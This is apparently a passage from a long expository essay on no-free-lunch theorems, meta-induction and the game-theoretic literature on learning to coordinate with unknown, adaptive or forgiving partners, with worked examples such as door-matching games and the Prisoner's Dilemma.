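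Schurz and Wolpert also dispute whether the NFL theorem depends on a uniform prior. Schurz correctly objects that Wolpert's even average over all priors is the uniform prior in another form, but his example covers only a single event. If a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. Over many tosses, however, past results are informative, and the prior is the one in the last column of the table. The average equals the uniform prior only if it includes all priors over whole sequences, not just those that describe a biased coin.

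Wolpert's last charge is that Schurz favours a prior that makes all proportions equally likely. Wolpert thinks this prior fits the physical world poorly. Statistical physics treats every detailed arrangement of a system's particles as equally likely, which makes some proportions vastly more common than others, and its predictions have survived thousands of experiments. Schurz denies that he ever favoured that prior. He adds that a prior, as he uses the term, is a degree of belief held before any evidence, so experiments on particles can't refute it.

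The earlier work supports the denial. Schurz and Thorn compared the two priors in 2017 and wrote that the question of which is more natural "has no objective answer". They did rule out the uniform prior, though, because they required a prior to give some probability to the sequences on which meta-induction wins, and the uniform prior gives them none.

According to Thorn and Psillos (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, the remaining question between the two sides is whether any NFL result doesn't in some way give zero weight to worlds with patterns. (Thorn is Schurz's co-author on the simulations.) Belot's theorems and the worst-case theorem for classification are candidates, since their conclusions don't average over worlds. They rule out a learner that succeeds everywhere, but meta-induction is consistent with them because it is guaranteed only to keep up with the methods in its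 pool.

### What goes into the pool

The move from meta-induction to ordinary induction has drawn separate objections. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji points to a method that agrees with induction up to today and predicts the opposite from tomorrow. Its record is as good as induction's, so comparing records gives no reason to prefer either. Schurz answers that nobody has used such a method, and that a finite mind can track only finitely many methods. He adds that a variant of meta-induction can keep up with every way of switching among the methods in its pool, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

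The first part of this answer is reasonable, but it reintroduces a bias, because leaving strange methods out of the pool has much the same effect as giving them a low prior probability. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this openly, adopting Schurz's restriction to accessible methods and treating accessibility as the learner's inductive bias. Their information vantage point is a way to measure accessibility.

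Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds as people invent new methods. Schurz cites a theorem that covers this case as long as the number of methods grows less than exponentially with time. Sterkenburg has also objected that meta-induction supports induction only for now and only for the next event. Schurz accepts the "for now", because new evidence can overturn any scientific conclusion. In 2024 he extended the approach to forecasts of distant events, but conceded that predictive success alone can't justify a law that is meant to hold forever.

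### A pool of guesses about Bob

Someone playing ten rounds with an unknown Bob can use exponential weights to combine several predictors of his choices. With only "always left" and "always right", the maximum expected regret is 1.9 points. If Bob always picks the same door, the expected score is 8.8 points, slightly less than the 9.5 of a learner that copies his last door. If Bob alternates, starting on the right, the expected score is 4.1 points, while the copier averages 0.5. Adding two predictors for a Bob who alternates, one for each starting door, raises the maximum expected regret to 2.6 points. The learner's expected score is then at least 7.4 points against any of the four patterns, without its designer knowing which one Bob will follow.

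Even a designer who knows nothing about Bob therefore has grounds to expect results close to those of the best guess in the pool. Whether those results are better than average depends on whether any of the guesses fits Bob. This affects the third step of the argument, that such a designer has no grounds to expect better than average results.

A learner can also use knowledge of Bob by adding a predictor based on it to the pool. Schurz and Thorn recommend that a forecaster who believes a specialised method suits the situation add it to the pool rather than rely on it alone. An eleventh predictor raises the bound for 1,000 rounds by only 0.7 of an error. The learner soon follows the specialist if the belief about Bob is right, and otherwise still has the other ten predictors to use.

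The guarantee for random choices holds only if Bob can't react to the learner's choice within the same round. The separate rooms in the door game ensure this. If Bob could see the learner's door first, he could avoid it every time, and no learner would score a point. Schurz considers this restriction on Bob unacceptable in an answer to Hume, and replaces the single learner with a group whose members split between the options in proportion to the weights.

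Bob can still react in later rounds, and external regret doesn't count the effect of those reactions. Suppose Bob opens on the left. If the learner also goes left, Bob stays there for all ten rounds. If the learner goes right, Bob tosses a coin to pick his door in every later round. A learner that opens on the right therefore expects 4.5 points from the remaining nine rounds, whatever it does. On the doors Bob actually picks, "always left" would have earned an average of 5.5 points, so the learner's regret against that predictor averages one point. But if the learner had gone left from the start, Bob would have stayed on the left and the learner would have earned ten points. Measuring that loss requires a kind of regret that accounts for how the partner would have reacted.

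## Partners as unknown problems

The second step of the argument is that meeting an unknown partner is the kind of problem the NFL theorems cover. It is easy to describe a partner as an unknown function. The difficulties are how the learner is scored and the assumption that all partners are equally likely.

### A partner as a function

Bob's strategy in the ten-round door game is a function that gives a door for each of the 1,023 possible histories of the learner's choices. Four steps show why every learner ties when all 2¹⁰²³ of these functions are equally likely:

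1. *No history repeats.* Each round adds a choice to the history, so the history before round seven is longer than any earlier one. Bob's strategy has an entry for it that the learner has never seen.
2. *The unseen entry is a coin toss.* After six rounds the learner has seen six entries. The strategies that agree with those six include every combination of doors in the other 1,017, so exactly half of them pick left in round seven.
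3. *Either door earns half a point.* Whichever door the learner picks, half of the remaining strategies match it.
4. *The rounds add up.* This holds in every round, whatever the learner did before, so every learner averages five points in ten rounds.

The whole distribution of scores is also the same for every learner. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns of hits and misses occurs under exactly 2¹⁰¹³ strategies, so any learner that doesn't randomise gets all ten points against one in every 1,024 strategies and no points against the same number.

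The proof is the same as the one for search, with histories in place of points and doors in place of values. Because no history repeats, the proof doesn't need a separate rule against trying a point twice. A searcher's choice only determines where to look next, while a player's choice also determines the payoff from Bob's door. This makes no difference in the door game, because both doors offer the same payoffs.

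### When actions carry different payoffs

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the learner's payoffs are these:

| | Partner picks Stag | Partner picks Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks Stag** | 1 | −1.2 |
| **Learner picks Hare** | 0 | 0 |

If all the partner's strategies are equally likely, the partner's next action is still equally likely to be Stag or Hare after any history. But Stag now averages (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1 a round and Hare averages 0, so a learner that always plays Hare beats one that always plays Stag by an average of 0.1 a round. It can choose Hare from the payoff table alone, without any information about the partner.

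For learners to tie by every measure, each action must have the same set of possible payoffs, as each door does with 1 and 0. If two actions have different sets, learners that start with different actions already differ in their chances of each score in the first round. For learners to tie only in average score, the actions just need equal average payoffs. For example, if a failed hunt lost 1 point instead of 1.2, Stag and Hare would both average 0, but ten rounds of Stag would leave the learner at least four points down about 17 per cent of the time, while ten rounds of Hare would never do so.

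Many familiar games fail even the weaker condition. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. With the usual payoffs, defecting earns 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, while cooperating earns 3 or 0. If all partner strategies are equally likely, defecting therefore averages 3 and cooperating 1.5. A uniform prior over partners is not neutral here, because under it the best choice is to pick the action with the highest average payoff and ignore everything the partner does.

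That can be bad advice if partners have habits. Suppose three learners each play ten rounds of the Stag Hunt with a partner who always picks the same action, which is equally likely to be Stag or Hare. One learner, the copier, opens with Hare and then repeats the partner's last action.

| Learner | Average score, all strategies equally likely | Average score, partner never changes |
|---|---|---|
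| Always Hare | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | −0.45 | 4.5 |
| Always Stag | −1 | −1 |

### Training a champion

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready found a setting where, for a related reason, some methods outperform others on average. They consider a designer who stages practice games between strategies, picks one strategy as champion, and enters it in a contest. They call this self-play, although the players need not be copies of each other. The designer sees only the payoffs from the practice games, not the full payoff table. The champion's score is its payoff against an opponent's most damaging reply.

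Their small example has two strategies for the champion, two replies for the opponent, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1. The payoff table therefore has four cells and sixteen possible versions, all equally likely. Suppose the designer is limited to two practice games. One method tests strategy 1 against both replies. It makes strategy 1 the champion if both payoffs are 1, and otherwise chooses strategy 2 untested. Another method tests each strategy against one reply and picks a strategy that got 1, if there is one, preferring strategy 1 if both did.

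| Method | Tables on which practice turns up a 1 | Tables on which the champion is sure of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies to one strategy | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| One reply to each strategy | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| No practice games | none | 4 of 16 |

The middle column scores the methods by the values they find, as the original theorem does, and they tie. The last column depends on payoffs that nobody has seen. Two tables can look identical in practice and still give the same champion different scores, because they differ in a reply that the designer never tried. The original proof requires the score to be fixed once the sample is fixed, so it doesn't apply to the last column.

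Testing every reply to one strategy does better because a strategy's guarantee is its lowest payoff against any reply. One good result is little evidence of that minimum, but a bad one can be enough to reject the strategy. If one strategy is known to guarantee 0.6 and another has already earned 0.3 in some game, further tests of the second are wasted. A method that skips them does better on average than one that doesn't, even with no knowledge of the table.

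The gap also appears in larger games. Suppose a game has ten strategies, ten replies and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer has ten practice games. By Wolpert and Macready's formulas, the champion's guaranteed payoff averages 0.123 if the designer tests all the replies to one strategy, 0.100 if the designer tests one reply to each strategy, and 0.091 with no tests. In their introduction, Wolpert and Macready describe algorithms that are superior "for all problems", which is true of these two testing methods in the sixteen-table example but not in general. In their simulations of larger games, the method that tests every reply did at least as well as the other on roughly 60 to 75 per cent of tables.

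The choice of champion matters even if the opponent isn't all-knowing. Suppose practice shows that strategy 1 scores 1/2 against a certain reply and strategy 2 scores 1 against the same reply. Against the most damaging reply, strategy 1 has an expected score of 1/2 and strategy 2 has 3/4. Against an opponent who replies at random, the expected scores are 5/8 and 7/8, so strategy 2 leads by 1/4 in both cases.

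Search algorithms again perform equally well on average when there is no later contest. In most models of biological evolution, populations change in response to each other but nobody picks a champion, so Wolpert and Macready conclude that the NFL theorem still applies, as long as the same combination of strategies and population sizes never recurs. Designing an organism to survive a future upheaval would be different, because its score would depend on conditions that the search had not sampled.

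Wolpert and Macready stipulate how the opponent will behave and treat the payoff table as the unknown, so their work does not involve predicting an unknown person. Their result counts against the second step only by showing that a problem with a second player may not have the form the theorem requires, even when every payoff table is equally likely.

### Searching for an equilibrium

Service and Tauritz (2008), in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, presented another free lunch and proposed sorting such results by *solution concept*, the definition of what counts as solving the game. The choice of definition can affect whether a free lunch exists. Lehre and Lin (2024), in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*, used a different definition from Wolpert and Macready's and proved that all algorithms perform equally well on average.

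The games studied are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Each game in the class has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and both players have the same number of strategies. The class is also closed under permutation, so shuffling the rows or columns of any game's payoff table gives another game in the class.

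A method searches for the equilibrium by naming a row and a column and learning the payoff where they cross. It finishes when it names the equilibrium's row or column. In the model behind the proof, each query uses up a row and a column, so a miss in a ten-by-ten table leaves a nine-by-nine table to search. Shuffling the remaining rows and columns would change nothing the method has seen, so the equilibrium is equally likely to be in any remaining cell. Every method therefore needs the same average number of queries, which is (*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/(6*n*) for a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, or 3.85 when *n* is ten.

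The tie depends on this way of counting. A method that stayed in the top row of a ten-by-ten table and tried one new column at a time would need 5.05 queries on average, because it would cover only one row.

This theorem and the free lunch for champions are consistent because they use different measures of performance. Wolpert and Macready's designer has to stop after a fixed number of games and choose a strategy whose worst reply may be untested, so it matters whether the tests covered many replies to a few strategies or a few replies to many. Lehre and Lin's searcher continues until it reaches the equilibrium and is scored on the time taken. Lehre and Lin attribute the difference to the solution concept, the performance measure and the kind of query allowed.

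They also examine games with more structure. In one game, two groups of *n* people vote for or against a proposal, and the first group wins if it casts at least as many votes in favour as the second. The searcher doesn't know which of each person's two options counts as "in favour". With twenty people in each group, there are about a trillion pairs of strategies, but the best methods only need a number of queries proportional to *n*. This is because each person's vote shifts the balance separately, so a method can work out the votes bit by bit.

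In another game, the first group's votes have no effect whenever they are close to evenly split. Most combinations of votes are, so most queries reveal nothing about the first group's best strategy, and the number of queries every method needs grows exponentially with *n*. In their conference slides, Lehre and Lin conclude that a searcher can benefit from competition "only if the game has a certain structure". The second voting game shows that the structure must also help the search.

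### How real partners differ from a uniform draw

In the door game, both doors have the same payoffs, so the tie is exact if all of Bob's strategies are equally likely. Finding out whether that assumption fits any real partner requires evidence about how people behave.

In a long game, a partner who doesn't randomise cannot physically satisfy the assumption. A hundred rounds allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ histories, and a typical strategy lists an unrelated move for each, which is more than anyone could remember. A person must follow a much shorter rule that treats many histories alike, so what Bob did in one situation is evidence about what he will do in another.

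The effect can be large. Suppose Bob reacts only to the learner's previous door. He then has eight possible strategies, each made up of an opening door, a reply to left and a reply to right. Suppose all eight are equally likely, and a learner opens on the left and records Bob's replies. If it has already seen Bob's reply to the door it just used, it picks the door he chose that time. Otherwise it uses the same door again. This learner averages 8.75 points out of ten. The tie fails because situations now repeat. It can also fail in search, when an algorithm may return to a point. Wolpert and Macready make the same exception for the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts.

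Bob's goals rule out even more strategies. He earns points for matching, so he has a reason to choose the same door again after a match. Fewer than one strategy in 10¹⁵³ always does this. If Bob is equally likely to have any of those strategies, he is still equally likely to choose either door after a miss. A learner that always goes left then averages 9.0 points, because the first match lasts for the rest of the game, while a learner that changes doors after every match averages 3.4.

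Over all 2¹⁰²³ strategies, both learners still average exactly five. On the strategies that break the rule, the learner that always goes left averages less than five, but only by less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of a point, because there are so many such strategies. A designer who expects partners to want points can ignore this shortfall.

Shared culture has a similar effect across partners. Suppose the learner plays one round with each of ten residents of a town where 90 per cent of people use the same door, but the designer does not know which. A learner that picks its first door at random and then copies the previous resident's choice averages about 7.9 points. It does equally well whichever door the town prefers, and its designer needs to know only that towns tend to have customs.

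Selection also removes some partners, since people tend to leave jobs and friendships where they can't coordinate with anyone. This adds less than it may seem to, because selection can only preserve regularities the population already has, as in Ebtekar and colleagues' thought experiment about evolution.

There is direct evidence that people are not uniform draws, even when they would like to be. In 1953 the information theorist Claude Shannon wrote a memo about a machine that plays a guessing game against a person. According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly predicts whether the person will move a lever left or right. It scores a point if it is right, and otherwise the person scores. The machine looks for certain kinds of pattern in the person's play and predicts that they will continue.

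Against a uniform draw, no such machine could be right more than half the time on average. According to Duane Bailey, Shannon thought people were a poor source of random behaviour and built machines to demonstrate it. Bailey wrote an online version and warns that it is quite hard to beat. Hagelbarger's machine, also from the 1950s, played a similar penny-matching game. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* presents it as a step towards computers that adjust themselves to a changing environment, which might help telephone companies serve customers with changing needs.

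These machines were fully general-purpose learners, because their designers built in nothing about the particular person at the lever, only a guess about which patterns people fall into. The quality of that guess matters. In *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues recreated both machines in software and found that Shannon's, though simpler, beats Hagelbarger's, and that a simple predictor of their own beats both. These contests between machines don't establish which would do best against people, but they do show that a learner with a fixed rule is itself a predictable opponent.

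The people in these games were trying to be unpredictable. A partner who wants to coordinate has the opposite incentive and should usually be easier to predict. In a contest, though, the uniform assumption can hold. People find it hard to choose randomly in their heads, but an opponent who tosses a fair coin each round behaves exactly like a uniform draw, and every learner in the guessing game then ties.

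Wolpert's objection to arguments of this kind is that showing a prior to be non-uniform doesn't tell anyone which method to use. A population of Bobs who always moved after a match would be just as far from uniform, but the learner that always goes left would score only 3.4 points with them. Bob's goals help the designer predict which way the prior departs from uniform. The payoff table shows that Bob gains from matching, so the designer has reason to expect him to stay after a match rather than move. If Bob gained from avoiding the learner, the designer would have reason to expect him to move. This still assumes that Bob understands the game and wants the points, but that is true of nearly everyone who would sit down to play, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about Bob in particular.

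## Partners who adapt in return

A designer who knows that Bob wants points can expect certain habits from him. But Bob may also be learning about his partner, in which case anything the learner tries can change what he does later. A learner that goes right once to see what happens may never find out how Bob would have played if it had stayed left. A partner who adapts is therefore harder to learn about than one who doesn't, even when both players want the same thing.

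### When a trial changes the partner

*Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player nothing. A partner that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's last action. Against this partner, a learner that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

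De Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that methods that keep external regret low learn to defect here. Defecting would have earned more against any fixed sequence of partner actions, and these methods don't account for how the partner might have acted differently in response.

The length of a trial also matters. The table shows the learner's average payoff when it switches to a new action against tit-for-tat and keeps playing that action for a while.

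| Rounds in the trial | Cooperating after a defection | Defecting after cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Defecting scores better in short trials and cooperating scores better in long ones, because the partner reacts one round late. A learner can't know how long a trial has to be unless it knows how slowly its partner reacts.

A partner's reactions can also help a learner that plans for them. Powers and Shoham describe a game in which one of the learner's two actions earns one point less than the other, whatever the partner does. If the learner keeps choosing the lower-scoring action, a partner who is learning will probably settle on a reply that gives the learner 3 points a round. The other action would lead the same partner to a reply that gives the learner only 2.

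### Adaptive regret

*Adaptive regret* is how much better the best fixed strategy would have done, counting how the partner would have reacted to it. Loftin and Oliehoek define it for games that never end. Let V(*a*, *b*) be the learner's expected average payoff per round when it follows strategy *a* and Bob follows strategy *b*. Given a set E of alternative strategies, the learner's adaptive regret is

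max V(*e*, *b*) − V(*a*, *b*),

where the maximum is over every *e* in E. The first term supposes that the learner had followed *e* from the first round and that Bob had reacted to that.

Their first example shows that this regret can be unavoidable. Suppose matching doors earns two points, and Bob has a third option, staying out, which earns one point whatever the learner does.

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right | Bob stays out |
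|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks left** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner picks right** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob goes left as long as the learner does, but if the learner ever goes right, he stays out for good. Another possible Bob does the same with the doors reversed. Both follow a *grim-trigger* strategy, in which one wrong move brings a permanent response. "Always left" earns 2 points a round with the first Bob, and "always right" earns 2 with the second.

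No single strategy can guarantee an average above 1.5 with both Bobs. Let *p* be the probability that the learner opens on the left. With the first Bob, it averages at most 2 if it opens on the left and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected average is at most 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. With the second Bob, its expected average is at most 2 − *p*. The two limits add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or less. A learner that picks its first door by a fair coin toss and then stays with it gets exactly 1.5 with both, which is an adaptive regret of 0.5. The learner can tell which Bob it has from his opening move, but by then, if it guessed wrong, it has already set off the trigger.

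In a harsher example from de Farias and Megiddo, the learner wins a point when two pennies differ and loses one when they match. Bob has a secret sequence of, say, ten heads and tails, and he plays at random for the first ten rounds. If the learner's choices in those rounds happen to equal his sequence, he shows tails forever after, and the learner can win every round by showing heads. Otherwise he keeps playing at random. For any learner, there is some sequence that it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing, and Bob's play in the first ten rounds doesn't reveal it. Against a Bob with that sequence, the learner averages at most about 0.001 points a round in the long run, while the right strategy would have averaged 1.

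### Partners who forgive

These Bobs never forgive a mistake, which is strange for someone who wants to cooperate. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore ask whether a learner could succeed with every partner who does forgive. The answer depends on how quickly the partner forgives.

With a *flexible* partner, each strategy *e* in E has a long-run average payoff μ. Whatever has happened before, if the learner follows *e* for *s* rounds, the expected difference between its average payoff over those rounds and μ is at most *c*/*s*ʳ. The constants *c* and *r* do not depend on the past, and *r* must be greater than 1/4. For example, if *c* is 1 and *r* is 1/2, a trial of 100 rounds estimates a strategy's long-run average payoff with an expected error of at most 0.1 points, no matter when the trial starts.

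With an *open-ended* partner, too, past mistakes do no permanent harm. The long-run average for each *e* is still μ after any history, but there is no limit on how long the learner may have to wait for it.

Some ordinary ways of learning are open-ended without being flexible. In *fictitious play*, Bob assumes that the learner will choose each door as often as it has in the past, and picks his best response. In the door game, he goes to whichever door the learner has used more. If the learner has gone left 100 times, it must go right for 100 rounds without earning a point before the counts are level. After 10,000 rounds on the left, it must go right for 10,000. A trial of any fixed length will therefore fail if it comes late enough, so this Bob is not flexible. But if the learner keeps going right, Bob always switches eventually, and the two match from then on.

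### Why no learner succeeds with all of them

Loftin and Oliehoek prove their main theorem with a door game that has N doors. Take any N of at least 3, any learning algorithm, and any positive δ smaller than (N − 2)/N. Then there is an open-ended Bob with whom the learner's adaptive regret, measured against strategies that always pick the same door, is at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)².

Since δ can be as small as we like, the bound for three doors is essentially 1/18, or about 0.06 points a round. It rises to 0.32 for ten doors and approaches 0.5 as N grows. (The last step of the proof weakens the bound to simplify the formula. Without that step, the bound for three doors is 1/12.) With two doors the bound is zero, so the theorem does not cover the original door game.

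The proof constructs a Bob to defeat each learner. Suppose first that the learner always settles on one door eventually. With a Bob who picks at random, it will almost certainly have settled after enough rounds, and there must be some door, say the third, on which it settles with a probability of at most 1/N. Now change Bob so that, after that many rounds, he goes to the third door whenever the learner has just used it and otherwise picks at random. A learner that stayed at the third door would match him every time. But one that has settled elsewhere still sees only random picks, so it never discovers that the third door would be better and averages 1/N. Its regret is at least about (N − 2)/N, which is 1/3 with three doors.

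Other learners never stop exploring. Each time such a learner moves to a new door, Bob uses his knowledge of the algorithm to work out a time by which it will almost certainly have left. He picks at random until then, and after that he matches the learner if it is still there. A learner that stayed at any door would therefore eventually earn a point a round, but this one nearly always leaves too soon. Its regret is at least about (N − 1)/N, which is 2/3 with three doors.

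Finally, a learner might settle in some games and keep exploring in others. If it keeps exploring with probability γ, the first kind of Bob causes a regret of at least about (N − 2)/N − γ, and the second at least about γ × (N − 2)/N. More exploration lowers the first bound and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. With three doors, this happens at γ = 1/4, where both bounds are about 1/12.

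This theorem supports the argument where the NFL theorems do not. It involves no average over partners, so it applies even though real people are nothing like uniform draws. It requires only that the designer cannot rule out any open-ended partner. The theorem supports only the weak reading of the fourth step, because a learner may still do well with many partners.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the bad cases are common. The Bob in the proof knows the learner's algorithm and uses it to avoid matching, although in a cooperative game he loses the same points. It may be that no computer program could play his part, because when a learner can decide at random whether to settle, predicting when it will move may require a calculation that never finishes. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable, open-ended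 partner.

They suggest ruling out a perverse Bob by assuming that he adapts only for a reason. One such assumption is that he uses a complicated strategy only if he expects it to beat every simpler one. Another is that he always responds sensibly to some plausible belief about the learner. They offer no algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption, though there are algorithms for several other assumptions.

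### Assuming a short memory

The *strategic experts algorithm* of de Farias and Megiddo works with flexible partners. It chooses among a list of strategies in phases:

1. In phase *i*, pick a strategy from the list at random with probability 1/*i*. Otherwise pick the one with the highest average payoff so far.
2. Follow it for one round if this is its first turn, two rounds if it is its second, and so on.
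3. Update its average, using only what it earned while the learner was following it.

Because the trials keep getting longer, earlier play eventually has little effect on the averages. If the partner is flexible, the learner's long-run average is, with probability 1, at least as high as the average the best strategy on the list would have achieved alone. When the partner plays tit-for-tat, a learner choosing between "always cooperate" and "always defect" learns to cooperate. But the algorithm never stops exploring, so a partner who is open-ended but not flexible can still defeat it by making it wait longer each time.

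Limiting the partner's memory is another way to make learning possible. Powers and Shoham consider partners who react only to the last *k* rounds. Without some such limit, they argue, a learner could find out nothing in a single game, because it never sees the same history twice. (The same fact made all learners tie in the door game under a uniform prior.)

A partner who remembers only the last round can still punish a single defection forever. A grim-trigger player does this by treating his own last defection as the signal to defect again. The learner has to defect to tell such a player from one who always cooperates, and that ends the cooperation. Powers and Shoham give two ways to exclude such partners. Either the partner may react only to the learner's actions and not to his own, or he must play every action with nonzero probability after every history. Alternatively, the learner can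 aim for the best average payoff still attainable after a bad start.

Their algorithm, *Manipulator*, then does nearly as well as the best response to any partner in this target class. With a copy of itself, it does nearly as well as in one of the game's best Nash equilibria, and with everyone else it is guaranteed only the security level. The training it needs grows exponentially with *k*. If Bob reacts to the learner's last ten choices of door, there are 1,024 recent histories to explore. Powers and Shoham's tests against other algorithms lasted 200,000 rounds, so the results don't help someone who will play only ten.

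Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games that move through different situations, with opponents who respond to the learner's whole plan for an episode. With five situations, ten steps per episode and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ simple plans, or about a million billion. Even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed rule for responding, the learner's regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes until it has played about 2⁵⁰ of them. Learning becomes feasible when the opponent also responds similarly to similar plans.

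In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) study a measure of regret that coincides with adaptive regret when memory is unrestricted. They prove that its average can shrink towards zero only if memory is restricted for both the opponents and the comparison strategies. Their algorithms assume that players behave similarly after similar histories, but allow players' strategies to change over time.

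### Assuming that the prior contains the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over Bob's strategies and updates it as he plays. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two such learners will come to predict each other's play if each one's prior gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

A learner can predict its partner accurately and still have high adaptive regret. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains that players learn to predict only what actually happens. They can be wrong forever about how a partner would respond to an action they never try. For example, two players who always defect may predict each other perfectly while each wrongly believes the other would never reciprocate cooperation.

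The grain of truth is also hard to ensure when Bob is learning too. Suppose each player is sure that the other chooses by tossing a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. The best response is to pick whichever action looks better on the evidence so far. Each player's choices then depend on past play, which the other had ruled out. A wider prior can have the same problem. If each player assumes that the other remembers *k* rounds, the best response requires remembering more than *k*.

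In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that in many games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) generalizes the result. For a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once: players can learn to predict any strategies in some set, the set is diverse, and it includes a best response to each player's own belief.

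The first condition may be too strong. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn play that is optimal for both of them. In a game where both gain by choosing different actions, a partner who kept choosing the same action as the learner would hurt himself, so the learner's prior can safely leave him out. With this weaker condition, Bayesian learning is possible in many coordination games. It remains a problem in games like matching pennies, where a partner gains by outguessing the learner.

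Foster and Young prove a strong result about such games in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Two players match pennies for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose they care only about the current round.

1. If A predicts that B will show tails, A has a definite best reply.
2. If B predicts that reply, B's own best reply is heads, so A's prediction was wrong.
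3. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.
4. A rational player chooses at random only when both actions have exactly the same expected value. If the players' tastes come from a continuous range, the probability of such an exact tie is zero.

Foster and Young extend the conclusion to players who plan ahead. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever priors or learning rules they use. The theorem assumes that the players optimise exactly and that their interests are almost completely opposed, so it gives little reason to expect a learner to fail with an ordinary person who wants to cooperate.

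### Learning how a group cooperates

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, assume that the partner comes from a *socially intelligent* group, their term for one whose members already cooperate well. Each member keeps external regret low with any partner. Any two members also do about as well together as they would in some Nash equilibrium, provided no other equilibrium is better for both. Members don't know each other's preferences in advance, so they must learn them during play.

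The published version, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (2025), gives the example of an AI assistant that joins a hospital's surgeons. Experienced surgeons prefer to work fast, while inexperienced ones prefer to be careful. Two surgeons who have never worked together might both start cautiously, and the experienced one might then gradually speed up as a signal.

A learner may know that a group is socially intelligent and still be unable to cooperate with its members. They may recognise each other by an arbitrary exchange, like a password, and play safe with anyone who gets it wrong. Suppose each member opens with a challenge of six actions, each chosen from ten, and the other must give the right reply. A learner that has watched no games can only guess, and one that has watched a few thousand will still not know the reply to most of the million possible challenges.

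The learner therefore needs records of members playing with each other, but it doesn't have to imitate them for a whole game. The *imitate-then-commit* method copies the group's behaviour just long enough for the two players to reach a good joint pattern. It then fixes its own choices, or the odds of each, to fit that pattern. A partner with low external regret will respond well to those choices, so the partner's payoff stays nearly as high or improves. (The measure of success here is the partner's payoff, not the learner's.)

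This can save a great deal of data. With two actions, the bound in the published version implies that roughly 100,000 recorded games are enough to bring the error from imperfect imitation below 0.1 if the learner imitates for three rounds, compared with roughly ten billion if it imitates for ten. The number of games actually needed may be much lower in both cases. The saving also depends on the group reaching good joint play within those three rounds.

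### Which assumptions describe a group

A designer can assume that people have short or forgiving memories and still have a general-purpose design, because the designer could make the same assumption in any town. But it is a claim about people, and it will sometimes be false because some people hold grudges permanently.

A target class can describe a group, such as "surgeons trained at this hospital", or just a kind of behavior, such as "anyone who reacts to the last three rounds". The same is true of a prior. But when both players are learning, Nachbar's results imply that their beliefs must already be compatible to some extent. That compatibility could come, for example, from shared experience or a common culture.

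The records that Loftin and colleagues require are knowledge about a group, and in this case the fourth step of the argument holds almost as stated. If a group relies on arbitrary signals and doesn't give outsiders time to learn them, general facts about people can't replace observations of its members. But the learner needs no advance information about the individual surgeon it will assist, because the surgeon's preferences become clear in the opening rounds.

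## What knowledge of a partner consists of and what it is worth

An AI assistant that joins a hospital's surgeons might start with records of how they work together, then learn during operations what each surgeon prefers. The fourth step of the argument is that high performance requires exploiting knowledge of the individuals or groups in a setting. This step doesn't distinguish between kinds of knowledge, which differ in who they cover, when the learner acquires them and what form they take, and some are worth far more than others.

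### Kinds of knowledge

| Who the knowledge covers | Example from the door game |
|---|---|
| An individual | Bob goes left |
| A type of person found in many places | Beginners change doors after a miss |
| A group with shared conventions | People in Bob's town go left |
| People in general | Someone who has just matched tends to stay |

A general-purpose learner can start with facts about types and about people in general, but it has to learn about Bob and his town during the game. The fourth step is therefore only interesting as a claim about what the learner knows before the first round. If the claim also covered knowledge gained during play, nobody would dispute it, because adapting to Bob means gaining and using that knowledge.

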